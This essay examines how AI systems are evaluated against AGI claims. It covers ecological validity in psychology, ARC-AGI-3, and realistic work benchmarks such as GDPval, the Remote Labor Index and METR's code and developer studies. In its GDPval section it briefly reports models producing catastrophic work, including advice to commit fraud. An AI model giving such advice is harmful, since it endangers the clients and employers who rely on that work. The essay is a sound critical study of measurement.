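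*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) questions the construct validity of ARC-AGI-3, arguing that performance depends on perception rather than planning. A model that receives a grid as thousands of numbers may fail because it cannot easily make out the objects. The foundation had argued that perception was not the obstacle, because Opus 4.6 could play well with the right harness. That result shows that a model can succeed with the format, but the format may still put it at a disadvantage compared with a person looking at a picture.

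A more basic objection is that a useful system need not learn efficiently. If a program drafts excellent contracts, its clients have no reason to care that it was trained on ten million of them. Chollet accepts this when people want a system only to do the task exactly as specified. His measure matters when a system has to handle situations its makers did not plan for. This is a good reason to test how efficiently a system learns, but not to equate efficient learning with intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it. A retired judge who struggles to learn new software may still reason very well about the law, and few people would call her unintelligent.

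### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No set of 55 games could establish that a system has this ability, and the foundation says it made clear at launch that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI. It calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but claims no more than that because the games have a narrow format, behave the same way every time and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

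The foundation's critics could reply that this makes its position impossible to refute, since it builds a harder test whenever a model passes the last one. The foundation describes the series as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and human-level AGI, and expects each version to become obsolete. Passing a version therefore shows that a model no longer has one suspected weakness, and the case against AGI then depends on finding another that people do not share. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to look for such a weakness in invention, with tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones.

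## What ecological validity means and why it is asked for

The psychologist Egon Brunswik introduced the term "ecological validity" in the 1940s to mean the correlation between a cue and what it indicates, not realism. *The Reality of “Real-Life” Neuroscience* (Holleman, Hooge and colleagues, 2020) explains this with the example of guessing a stranger's age. You can't see age itself, so you go by hair, skin, posture and clothes. The ecological validity of grey hair is the strength of its correlation with age. Brunswik used a separate term, cue utilisation, for the correlation between grey hair and your guesses, which shows how far you rely on it.

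Brunswik thought that experiments often misrepresented the correlations between cues and what they signal. In some experiments of his day, a rat would always find food behind a black door and never behind a white one. Few cues outside a laboratory are as reliable as door colour was here, so the experiments showed how rats learn when there is no uncertainty. School mathematics problems have a similar fault, because they usually contain every number the solver needs and no others. A solver can get many of them right by using all the numbers, but that wouldn't work with a gas bill, where many of the numbers are irrelevant to any one question.

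His remedy was "representative design", which means sampling situations as carefully as one samples people. The researcher says which situations the result should apply to, then draws the experiment's situations from that set. Brunswik's former student Kenneth Hammond (1998), in *Representative Design*, describes the "double standard" this was meant to end. Psychologists would recruit hundreds of participants to draw conclusions about people in general, but might ask them all to judge the character of a single person and still draw conclusions about how well people judge others. Hammond's rule is that results apply only to the kinds of people and circumstances the researcher sampled. When the subject is one AI system, the generalisation depends almost entirely on the sample of situations.

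### How the term came to mean realism

Hammond dates the change of meaning to the early 1970s, when somebody, he isn't sure who, used "ecological validity" for the hope that results would hold outside the laboratory, and the new usage stuck. He finds it ironic that people who had never accepted representative design were now demanding a vague version of it under the wrong name. He calls the "real world" that experiments were supposed to resemble "an absurd concept", because nobody had said what was in it.

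In *The ‘Real-World Approach’ and Its Problems* (2020), Holleman and colleagues show that psychologists apply the term to stimuli, tasks, settings, results, theories and data, often without defining it. The developmental psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner gave one of the clearer definitions, based on whether the participants' surroundings had the properties the researcher assumed. His definition doesn't require realism, so a laboratory can be a good place to study how children react to somewhere strange, even though it may be a poor place to study how they behave at home.

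Holleman and colleagues trace the problem with the term "ecological validity" to a dispute about animal experiments at the end of the nineteenth century. Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes and timed how long they took to find the latch. Wesley Mills objected that cats in small enclosures could not act naturally. Thorndike replied that Mills had only called the boxes unnatural, without saying what specifically was wrong with them. Holleman and colleagues think many modern complaints about artificial experiments are no more specific than Mills's, and that the term is therefore too vague to guide study design. They want researchers to name the situation they care about. For example, they think someone who has watched people bake a cake together should make claims about attention during cake-baking before making any about "real-world" attention.

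This advice applies easily to AI. A tester can build a task from a description like "answering complaints to an electricity company, in English, with access to the customer's account", but not from "real-world writing", which could mean almost anything.

### Three demands under one name

People who ask for ecological validity may want representative tasks, realistic conditions or tasks that people value. The electricity company could make its test's tasks representative by drawing 200 letters at random from last year's post. It could make the conditions realistic by letting the system look up accounts, ask the customer a question and wait for the reply. Or it could concentrate on letters where a good answer matters most, such as those from customers about to lose their supply.

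A test can meet one of these demands and fail the others. A random sample of letters would be representative but might consist mostly of changes of address, which matter less to customers than disconnections. If the company turned the same letters into multiple-choice questions, the tasks would still be representative but the conditions would not be realistic. A test made up entirely of disconnection cases would cover what customers care about most but give a poor estimate of how the system performs on an average day.

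Truong, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance*, divide realism further into realistic content and realistic style. They worked with social workers in American schools who describe a classroom incident to a chatbot and ask for questions to discuss with the teacher. A test prompt has realistic content if it describes an incident that a social worker might bring to the chatbot, and realistic style if its phrasing, tone and length resemble those of the social workers' own prompts. An AI-generated prompt could easily describe a realistic incident in an unrealistic style.

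Psychologists who test patients' memory and attention also distinguish between a test's resemblance to everyday life and its ability to predict everyday functioning, according to *Utilizing Technology to Enhance the Ecological Validity of Cognitive and Functional Assessments*. Resemblance is a matter of judgement, but researchers can check whether test scores predict how patients manage at home. For example, a test that doesn't resemble shopping might still predict who will struggle at the supermarket.

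Morris and colleagues mention alignment with real-world tasks, but they mostly emphasize value. They want tests of skills that people would value in an AGI, whether that value is economic, social or artistic. They expect the best tasks to be open-ended or interactive, even though people may have to judge the results. They warn that psychological tests designed for people may lack ecological validity when a machine takes them. They don't say which population of situations a tester should sample from, or in what proportions.

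### How the mix of tasks changes the score

Those proportions can decide the result. Suppose system A gets 90 percent of short questions right but completes only 30 percent of long projects, while system B manages 70 percent of each. The test is 80 percent short questions and 20 percent long projects, but the job it is supposed to represent is 30 percent short questions and 70 percent long projects.

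| System | Short questions | Long projects | Score with the test's mix | Score with the job's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 30% | 78% | 48% |
| B | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

A's test score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 30 = 78 percent, and its score on the job's mix is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 30 = 48 percent. The test ranks A above B, so an employer who trusted it would choose the worse system for the job. The individual questions are sound, but their proportions don't match the job's. Adding thousands more questions in the same proportions would make the estimate of 78 percent more precise but no closer to 48 percent.

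The job's mix of tasks depends on whether the tester counts tasks or working time. Suppose the test contains 80 questions that take a person five minutes each and 20 projects that take five hours each. The questions make up 80 percent of the tasks but about 6 percent of the working time. Weighted by time, A scores about 34 percent.

Reporting the two kinds of task separately largely solves the problem, because readers can then apply whatever weights suit them. But this works only if the test includes some long projects, because otherwise no reweighting can reveal A's weakness.

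For a particular job, a tester can examine records of the work and choose a defensible mix of tasks. This is harder for AGI because a claim that a system can do "most cognitive tasks" refers to a population of tasks that nobody has listed, so there are no true proportions for a test to match. Brunswik's method can therefore support a claim about answering an electricity company's letters much better than a claim about general intelligence. Someone who makes the broader claim can at least say which kinds of task the test sampled and which it left out.

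### What benchmarks actually contain

In AI research, the case for more realistic tests owes a good deal to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). Truong and colleagues cite it for the complaint that most public benchmarks target "universal" abilities unconnected to any particular use, and for the advice to test models on the kinds of input that real users provide. Morris and colleagues cite it when they warn that tests which are easy to score automatically may miss the skills people value. If the complaint about "universal" benchmarks is right, a high score on one may lead people to believe that a model has a general ability when the test sampled only a convenient part of it.

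Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give evidence of how common the problem is in *Measuring what Matters*. They started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts chose and reviewed 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models.

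Fewer than 10 percent of these benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as turning a request in plain English into a correct database query. About 41 percent used at least some constructed tasks, such as answering questions about what the speakers in an invented conversation believe, and 28.5 percent used only constructed tasks. Others used partly realistic tasks, such as carrying out real people's shopping requests on a mock website.

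Sampling was often weak too. Bean and colleagues report that 27 percent of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data that was easy to get, while 17 percent included random samples from a defined set of tasks. They give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how well it handles larger numbers.

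The paper reports comparisons with a more realistic setting for 31.2 percent of benchmarks, but the detailed coding in its appendix suggests that most of these are the 119 benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves. Only 23, about 5 percent of all the benchmarks, made a comparison, for example by checking a medical exam score against how well the model helps doctors in practice. So for most of the benchmarks, nobody had shown whether the lack of realism mattered.

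The review has limits. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out tests that companies released without peer review and everything published after 2024, including many of the more work-like tests described in the next section.

### The case for artificial tests

Psychologists had already argued about this in memory research. In *Ecological validity and the real-life/laboratory controversy in memory research*, Kvavilashvili and Ellis recount how Ulric Neisser opened a 1978 conference by attacking a century of laboratory work. He said that kindergarten children already knew most of what it had found, such as that stories are easier to remember than lists of words, and that it had ignored questions people cared about, such as why they forget appointments. He also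 doubted that its findings would hold in everyday life, because its materials had few counterparts there.

Banaji and Crowder (1989), in *The Bankruptcy of Everyday Memory*, answered that a natural setting does not make a result general, and that other sciences would have made no progress if restricted to natural settings. They asked readers to imagine astronomy with only the naked eye, or chemistry without test tubes. In some everyday-memory studies, researchers asked people to telephone from home at an agreed time. As Kvavilashvili and Ellis note, the researchers could not control whether participants used reminders, or remembered the call but didn't bother to make it. Such a study may look realistic and still reveal little about memory. A tester who watches an AI system fail at a month-long project has the same trouble working out why it failed.

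Artificial experiments can also produce results that hold widely. In 1897 Adolf Jost had people learn nonsense syllables with 24 repetitions. They recalled about three times as much when the repetitions were spread over 12 days as when they were packed into three. Later researchers found the same advantage for spaced practice in classrooms and among postal workers learning to type postcodes. Kvavilashvili and Ellis conclude that Jost's experiment was as ecologically valid as the later ones, because they regard generalising to everyday life as more important than resembling it. They admit that such examples were still relatively rare, partly because memory researchers seldom tried to repeat laboratory findings in everyday settings.

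The psychologist Douglas Mook offered a different defence of artificial experiments in 1983. He argued that many experimenters don't intend to generalise to everyday life. They may be testing a theory's prediction about what should happen in the laboratory, or showing that something can happen even if it rarely does. When they do generalise, the artificial setting may even strengthen the conclusion. This argument fits some AI tests well. If a model can follow a rule written in newly invented symbols, its success is informative because it can't have memorised the answer.

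These are good reasons to keep artificial tests, but they support an AGI claim less than they first appear to. The direction of Jost's effect, that spacing helps, carried over from syllables to the postal workers, but nobody could have used his results to predict how many postcodes a sorter would remember. A verdict about AGI usually requires a level of performance, such as doing at least as well as the median skilled adult, and levels depend heavily on the mix and conditions of the tasks. Mook's defence also doesn't cover a company that uses a puzzle score to advertise what its model will do at work, because that company intends to generalise.

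Neisser's position was less extreme than his speech. In 1976 he had asked psychologists to study "variables that are ecologically important rather than those that are easily manageable", and had said this would not mean an end to laboratory experiments. By 1988 he was praising the laboratory work of the previous decade. Banaji and Crowder agreed that realistic methods with generalisable results would be best. The part of Neisser's complaint that remains is that researchers should not choose questions for convenience, and Morris and colleagues make a very similar point about tests that are easy to automate.

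### Whose tasks count as valuable

When testers select tasks because people value them, someone has to decide which people's views count. For *Towards Real-World Validity in Generative AI Benchmarks*, Li, Hagar and colleagues (2025) turned to people who do the work, holding a day-long workshop with 23 journalism practitioners from the United States, including reporters, editors, engineers and professors. In a survey beforehand, the participants rated the importance of various tasks and values. The researchers then used these ratings and earlier research to choose six uses of AI, such as summarising and fact-checking, and six values, such as accuracy and transparency.

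This is much better than having computer scientists guess what journalists need. But the researchers chose people who had used or developed AI tools for news, and they may not share the priorities of colleagues who avoid such tools. The workshop also wasn't designed to represent readers, or people who appear in the news and might care more about fairness than speed. Li and colleagues found that balancing the needs of different groups was one of the difficulties in designing an evaluation. Broadening "value" beyond money, as Morris and colleagues do, makes these disagreements more likely, because a good joke and a correct tax return can't be measured in the same unit.

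In practice, the available data often determines which abilities are tested realistically. Li and colleagues point out that researchers can cheaply build realistic tests from existing material, such as software faults and their fixes reported on public websites. That approach doesn't work in fields that have no public record of everyday practice. Programming is therefore easier to test realistically than comforting a bereaved friend or settling a dispute between neighbours, although plenty of people would value those abilities more. Paid office work also tends to come with documents, deadlines and finished products that a tester can use, while unpaid care mostly doesn't.

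Morris and colleagues leave out physical tasks, which narrows the selection further. Many jobs mix physical and cognitive work, and a test that covers only a nurse's paperwork is not a representative sample of nursing. A set of realistic tests could therefore show only that a system is good at the digital part of well-paid work, which is important to know but is a smaller claim than saying it is AGI.

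### Potential performance and everyday performance

Two of the six principles can conflict, as the image generator DALL-E 2 shows. It is "Expert" at its best but perhaps only "Competent" for ordinary users. Under "potential, not deployment", its best work should determine its level. Yet Morris and colleagues say that ecologically valid benchmarks should "approximate deployed rather than idealized performance". As evidence that most users can't get the best out of such systems, they cite user studies and online marketplaces where skilled prompt writers sell their prompts.

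The "Expert" rating is poorly supported. That level requires a system to match the 90th percentile of adults who have the relevant skill, but Morris and colleagues justify the rating by saying that DALL-E 2's pictures are better than most people could draw, and most people are not skilled illustrators. Even if the rating were correct, the same system would have two levels, and the paper doesn't say which one counts.

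Morris and colleagues introduced the principle about potential so that laws, customs or safety concerns would not affect whether a system counts as AGI. Testing under everyday conditions only partly conflicts with that aim, because it doesn't require anyone to release the system. For example, a tester could invite 100 ordinary people into a room, give each of them an hour with an unreleased image generator, and have judges compare the pictures with illustrators' work.

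If a professional needs 40 attempts to find a prompt that works, some of the credit for the picture belongs to the professional, much as Chollet gave programmers the credit for early chess programs. This may not matter much for a narrow image generator, but it matters for a general system, because Morris and colleagues count asking for clarification and understanding other people among the abilities an AGI should have. A system that produces excellent work only for expert prompters is weak in those abilities. The result with ordinary users is therefore better evidence about whether the system is an AGI, unless what keeps them from getting good work is trivial, such as a badly placed button.

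Tests for dangerous abilities are an exception. Morris and colleagues lean towards including them, with the system isolated so it can't do harm. Someone trying to misuse a system might well try hundreds of prompts or buy an effective one, so a tester who tried only what an ordinary user would type could badly underestimate the danger.

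## How realistic tests work and what they have found

Bean and colleagues' review stopped at 2024, when few benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Researchers have since built tests from office work, freelance commissions and live software projects. Testers usually have less control over more realistic tests. They have the most control when the AI works on a simulated desktop that a script can check, and the least when people use AI to help with their own jobs.

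### Computer workflows and partial credit

OSWorld, a benchmark from 2024, gives a system a working computer and an instruction, such as to update a bookkeeping sheet from a folder of recent transactions. The researchers who chose the tasks also wrote scripts that check the files and settings afterwards. At launch, the best model completed about 12 percent of the tasks, compared with about 72 percent for people. The scripts make the test easy to repeat, but they check only what the researchers thought to include. Results on OSWorld's successor, OSWorld 2.0, differ considerably depending on whether a system has to finish a computer workflow or gets credit for parts of it.

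Such a gap can arise because small chances of error add up over many steps. Suppose a workflow has 30 steps, a system gets each one right 98 percent of the time, and success at one step does not change the chance of success at the others. If the tester gives credit for each step, the system scores 98 percent on average, but the chance that it gets all 30 right is 0.98^30, or about 55 percent. Over 100 steps, the chance is about 13 percent. To complete all 30 steps nine times out of ten, the system would need to get each step right about 99.65 percent of the time.

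The steps in a real workflow are rarely independent, since one cause, such as a misread instruction, can produce several mistakes. In the extreme case, a system gets every step right in 98 percent of workflows and every step wrong in the other 2 percent. It still averages 98 percent per step, but it completes 98 percent of workflows instead of the 55 percent expected if the steps were independent.

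A system may also notice and correct its mistakes. If the one in the example corrected half of them before they did any harm, it would complete about 74 percent of the 30-step workflows. But a system that loses track of its instructions as the work goes on will do worse than its success rate on short tasks suggests. One mistake can also cause others, as when a wrong figure spoils every total below it. The later mistakes reduce the partial score but not the rate of complete success, because the workflow had already failed at the first one.

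Partial credit is just as hard to interpret in office work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on jobs that staff at Epoch AI, a research organisation, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October 2026, with an average of 65 percent of the marks on the testers' rubric. That average could mean that a system does about two-thirds of every job, or that it does 65 percent of the jobs perfectly and earns no marks on the rest. An employer would probably much prefer the second, as long as someone could tell which jobs were finished.

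### Office tasks judged against a professional

GDPval, OpenAI's test of office work, uses human judges instead of scripts. To build it, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. From these they chose 44 mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The main results come from 220 of these tasks, which take a professional about seven hours on average.

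The system receives a request, any reference files it needs and the full context, and must produce work such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Other professionals from the same occupation compare its work with a human expert's, without being told which is which. They can sometimes guess, because models have recognisable styles and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

In the first results, from 2025, the judges rated Claude Opus 4.1's work at least as good as the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. In March 2026, OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4.

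A model can lose one of these comparisons and still produce something useful. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5's losing work. The experts most often rated it acceptable but worse than the human's. In about 23 percent of cases, they disagreed with the original judge and preferred the model's version. They rated about 29 percent of the work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3 percent as catastrophic because of failures such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

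GPT-5 won about 39 percent of comparisons with experts' work. If we assume that its winning work was usable, the ratings imply that at most about 18 percent of all its work was unfit for use. The model therefore looks weak when judged on whether it beats an expert, but fairly strong when judged on whether someone could use its work. An employer can't tell from either figure how often a busy reviewer would miss a catastrophic mistake.

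GDPval also leaves out much of what makes office work hard. It has no tasks that depend on talking to other people, using a company's own software or knowing things that nobody has written down. Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the requests to 42 percent of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

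In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed GDPval and two other tests of digital work. They expect systems that score higher to be more useful, but conclude that even very high scores would not show that a system could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. That seems right for GDPval, because someone has already decided what needs doing and collected most of the material, which is often a large part of a professional's job.

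### Whole freelance projects

The *Remote Labor Index* uses projects that people had already been paid to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired 358 freelancers through Upwork and bought samples of their past work. The final set has 240 projects, including some from other sources, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half of the projects took the professional more than 11.5 hours, and half cost more than $200.

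A system gets the client's brief and input files. Three evaluators then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best system in the first round, an agent called Manus, had a rate of 2.5 percent. Freelancers had earned $1,720 for the projects it passed, out of $143,991 for all the projects.

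Many of the failures were obvious. Systems delivered corrupted files, or an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. The evaluators marked about 46 percent of the deliverables as poor quality and 36 percent as incomplete.

Mazeika and colleagues report that their evaluators agreed 94.4 percent of the time. Nearly every project failed, so agreement would have been high even by chance. Two people who each rejected 97 percent of projects at random would agree about 94 percent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators agree on which projects deserve to pass. Mazeika and colleagues also expect agreement to fall as the systems' work becomes more complex.

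About eight months after the first results, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, 8.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3 percent for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 percent for Fable 5 and explains that the evaluators had judged only 218 of the 240 projects before the American government restricted access to the model.

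Some of the increase since 2025 may come from a better setup rather than better models. In the newer tests, each system had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A separate AI critic reviewed the work and sent it back for changes. The Center for AI Safety says this improved the results but does not report the new models' scores without it. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of setup, although with a larger budget, so better models probably account for at least part of the increase.

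Even a score of 100 percent would leave some remote work untested. The index excludes team management, work that involves dealing with the client (such as tutoring), and work whose results take time to appear (such as improving a website's search ranking).

### Code that passes its tests

Software is unusually easy to grade automatically because programmers already write tests to check that their code works. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how far people can rely on those tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects, and asked people who maintain three of those projects whether they would accept fixes that AI systems had written between 2024 and 2025.

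The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. They also turned down about a third of the human-written fixes that their projects had accepted, and METR's estimate already adjusts for this. Maintainers may reject a fix that passes the tests because it breaks something else, doesn't follow the project's style or will be hard for others to change later.

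An earlier METR exercise, in 2025, had a similar result. On 18 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests 38 percent of the time, but none of it was ready for the project to use without changes.

These findings show that the test score overstated how much finished work the systems produced, but not that the systems were incapable of producing acceptable code. METR gave them no chance to revise their code after a review, as a human programmer normally could, and a maintainer's complaint about missing documentation might take only a few minutes to fix. The systems are also old by now, so METR's results don't establish how large the gap is for models released in late 2026.

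### Developers working with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial to measure how much AI helped people, rather than how well it worked alone. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway, averaging about two hours each. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the developer could use AI.

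The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still believed it had cut their time by about 20 percent. This is good evidence against relying on people's own estimates of how much AI helps them, even when they know the work extremely well.

The trial is weaker evidence about how useful AI is in general. The developers already knew their large, mature projects in detail, so they had less to gain from help than a newcomer would. They also mostly used models from early 2025.

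METR started a second experiment later that year and reported on it in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the original trial now took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI, with a plausible range of 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took about 4 percent less time, with a range that also included no effect.

METR does not consider these results reliable. Many developers refused to take part, or held back some tasks, because they did not want to work without AI. AI probably helps most on the tasks they held back, so the experiment is likely to underestimate its benefit. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Researchers could force people to work without AI, but they would then no longer be studying how those people normally work.

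### Why the results differ

GDPval's 47.6 percent and the Remote Labor Index's 2.5 percent, both from 2025, measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that one is wrong.

| Test | Context supplied | What counts as success | Human help during the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | An instruction and a working computer | A script finds the right result | None |
| GDPval | A detailed request and reference files | An expert judges it at least as good as a professional's work | None |
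| Remote Labor Index | A client's brief and input files | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept it | None |
| METR's code review | A description of the problem and the existing code | A maintainer would accept it | None |
| METR's developer trial | Whatever the developer knows or can find | The developer finishes sooner | Throughout |

Context explains part of the variation. GDPval's requests include instructions that a colleague would often have to ask for, and performance fell when the researchers removed them. The freelance briefs in the Remote Labor Index also contain what the professional needed, so missing context is probably not the main reason for the low scores there. The type of work matters more, because a system that writes good reports may be unable to check whether a 3D model has the right shape or whether a game is playable.

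Task length has a less consistent effect. Models did best on GDPval tasks that take a person under two hours, and did steadily worse as tasks got longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as human working time rose. The Center for AI Safety points out that transcribing music may be quick for a professional but beyond current models, while a model can finish in minutes some digital art or coding that would take a person hours. Human hours are therefore a poor substitute for the number of steps in the earlier calculation, at least across such varied work. This also limits how widely testers can use time horizons, covered in the next section.

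The judges' question matters as well. In GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, evaluators judge the finished product. An employer also has to consider how long it takes someone to check the product and put it right. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate this with a simple formula:

expected time = model's time + checking time + (1 − w) × professional's time

Here w is the share of tasks on which the model's work beats the professional's. The formula assumes that the professional checks the model's work and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole job themselves.

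On average, a professional takes 404 minutes to do one of the 220 tasks and 109 minutes to check a model's attempt. GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes and wins 39 percent of the time. If the professional checks every attempt and redoes the task whenever GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. Using GPT-5 therefore makes the professional only about 1.12 times as fast, even though GPT-5 produces its attempt about 90 times as fast as the professional does the task.

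With GPT-4o, which won 12.5 percent of the time, the professional would be slower than without AI. A model would have to win more than about 28 percent of the time to make the professional faster. METR's developers may have lost time in much the same way, by checking and correcting code that was often nearly right.

The formula underestimates the models in some respects, because professionals can usually repair a draft without starting again and get faster at checking with practice. But it also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that nobody catches. Improving a model can therefore make it much more useful or hardly more useful at all, depending on how much checking its users still have to do.

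### What realism costs

Realistic tests are expensive because qualified people have to grade them. In GDPval, each comparison took an expert more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues had each model attempt each of the 220 tasks three times, and three experts judged every attempt. If the experts made each comparison separately, grading one model took close to 2,000 hours of their time. Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index spent only about 11 minutes on each judgement, which is affordable but may be too little time to find a subtle fault in an architectural plan.

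Expert opinions also vary. GDPval's experts agreed with one another 71 percent of the time. An automatic grader agreed with them 66 percent of the time, which suggests that it could replace them at little cost in accuracy. The experience with the Remote Labor Index is a warning against doing so. Researchers there adjusted an AI judge to match human decisions about older models, then applied it to newer ones:

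| Model | Automation rate according to people | According to the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but it overstated their success rates by a factor of two or three. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. An AI judge could miss this because it has to open and inspect the 3D file to notice, and current systems are often bad at using 3D software.

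High costs also mean fewer tasks and fewer repetitions. Of the 240 projects in the Remote Labor Index, Opus 4.8 completed only five more than GPT-5.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Automatic grading allows much more repetition. In *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, Roig (2025) describes his company's test, which has 570 simple office tasks, such as querying a database, and is normally run in full eight times. Even with eight runs, his estimate of how much a model's score varies from run to run has an error of about 27 percent.

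Test questions can also leak into a model's training data. Roig cites an evaluation of GPT-4 on programming puzzles from the website Codeforces. GPT-4 regularly solved easy puzzles published before 5 September 2021 and none of those published later, which strongly suggests that it remembered the answers. Roig's own test guards against this by changing the data and details of each question every time. That works for database queries, but swapping a few numbers can't produce thousands of equally realistic ring designs or legal disputes. Mazeika and colleagues instead keep 230 of their projects private. OpenAI published the requests and files for GDPval's 220 tasks, which lets others check the tasks but makes it easier to train models on them.

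Realistic tasks also go out of date. Most of the Remote Labor Index projects whose dates are known come from the five years before the test, and their prices are not adjusted for inflation. If clients start making their own logos with AI, freelancers will get fewer such jobs, and a sample of old projects will no longer represent the market. A fixed set is still useful for comparing models over time, but each year it is less likely to represent current work.

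Finally, a realistic test measures a model together with its prompt and the software around it. Patwardhan and colleagues raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 percentage points with a prompt that told it to check its work and formatting. The model had not changed, as with the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3.

### Predicting performance at work from ability scores

Because realistic tests are slow and specific, some researchers would rather measure a system's abilities once and use the results to predict how it will do at many kinds of work. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with a high jumper. If we know she can clear two metres, we can predict she will fail at three. Knowing that she has cleared 85 percent of her jumps doesn't help unless we also know how high the bars were.

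In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), Lexin Zhou and colleagues developed a way to measure how demanding a benchmark question is. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand and had a language model rate questions on each. They could then use a system's results on these questions to estimate the level of demand at which it starts to fail and to predict its results on new questions. Microsoft, which took part in the work, reported that these predictions were about 88 percent accurate for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

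That figure needs to be compared with the accuracy of always predicting success, which would be 80 percent for a model that answers 80 percent of questions correctly. The predictions were also about benchmark questions, so they do not show that the method works for jobs.

Prunty and colleagues tried to extend this approach to work:

1. Two language models rated the demands of 19,535 questions from existing benchmarks. The researchers grouped these demands into eight broad abilities, including language, social cognition and planning.
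2. They estimated six AI systems' level on each ability from the questions they got right and wrong.
3. They asked 410 employees to choose the five most important activities in their work. For each activity, the employees divided 100 points among the abilities that mattered most.
4. They combined the two sets of results into a suitability score for each system on each activity.

The score is a weighted geometric mean, which penalises uneven abilities. If an activity depends equally on language and planning, a system with levels of 16 and 1 scores √(16 × 1) = 4, while one with 6 and 6 scores 6. An ordinary average would put the uneven system ahead, by 8.5 to 6. The choice of average is an assumption about how far excellent writing can make up for poor planning, and Prunty and colleagues let users change it.

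To check the method, Prunty and colleagues simulated 20 systems with known abilities and tried to recover their suitability scores from the simulated answers. They put pairs of systems in the right order 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing, and the correlation between the true and estimated rankings was 0.91. These results are good, but the test was favourable because they used the same assumptions to generate the answers and to analyse them. They did not compare the scores with how well any system did real work, so it is still unknown how accurately the method predicts that.

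The results also gave little guidance on which system to use for which job. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on all 18 activities, and the order of the others changed little. Most activities seemed to need a similar mix of knowledge, language and planning, so a system that was better overall was better at nearly everything. The activities may really be this similar, or the similarity may come from the method, because employees could choose only five abilities per activity and rarely chose ones that people use without noticing, such as keeping track of objects that are out of sight.

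The questionnaire recorded how important each ability is to a job, but not how much of it the job needs. Language may be the most important ability for both a receptionist and a treaty negotiator, but the negotiator probably needs far more of it. The suitability scores can therefore be used to compare systems, but not to estimate their chances of success. Predictions about very demanding work are especially uncertain because none of the benchmark questions reached the highest level of demand on any of the eight abilities.

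Burnell and colleagues also want to measure separate abilities, but alongside realistic tests rather than in place of them. They would use ability scores to help explain why a system fails, and tests of complete workflows to decide whether to deploy it. Before anyone judges a new model's work on the Remote Labor Index, researchers could use its ability scores to predict which projects it will complete. This would test whether the scores can do more than help explain failures.

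## Measuring progress by levels, profiles and scales

One way to interpret test results is to place the system on a path towards AGI, as Morris and colleagues recommend. People who define AGI differently can then agree that a system is "Competent" and disagree only about whether that stage counts as AGI.

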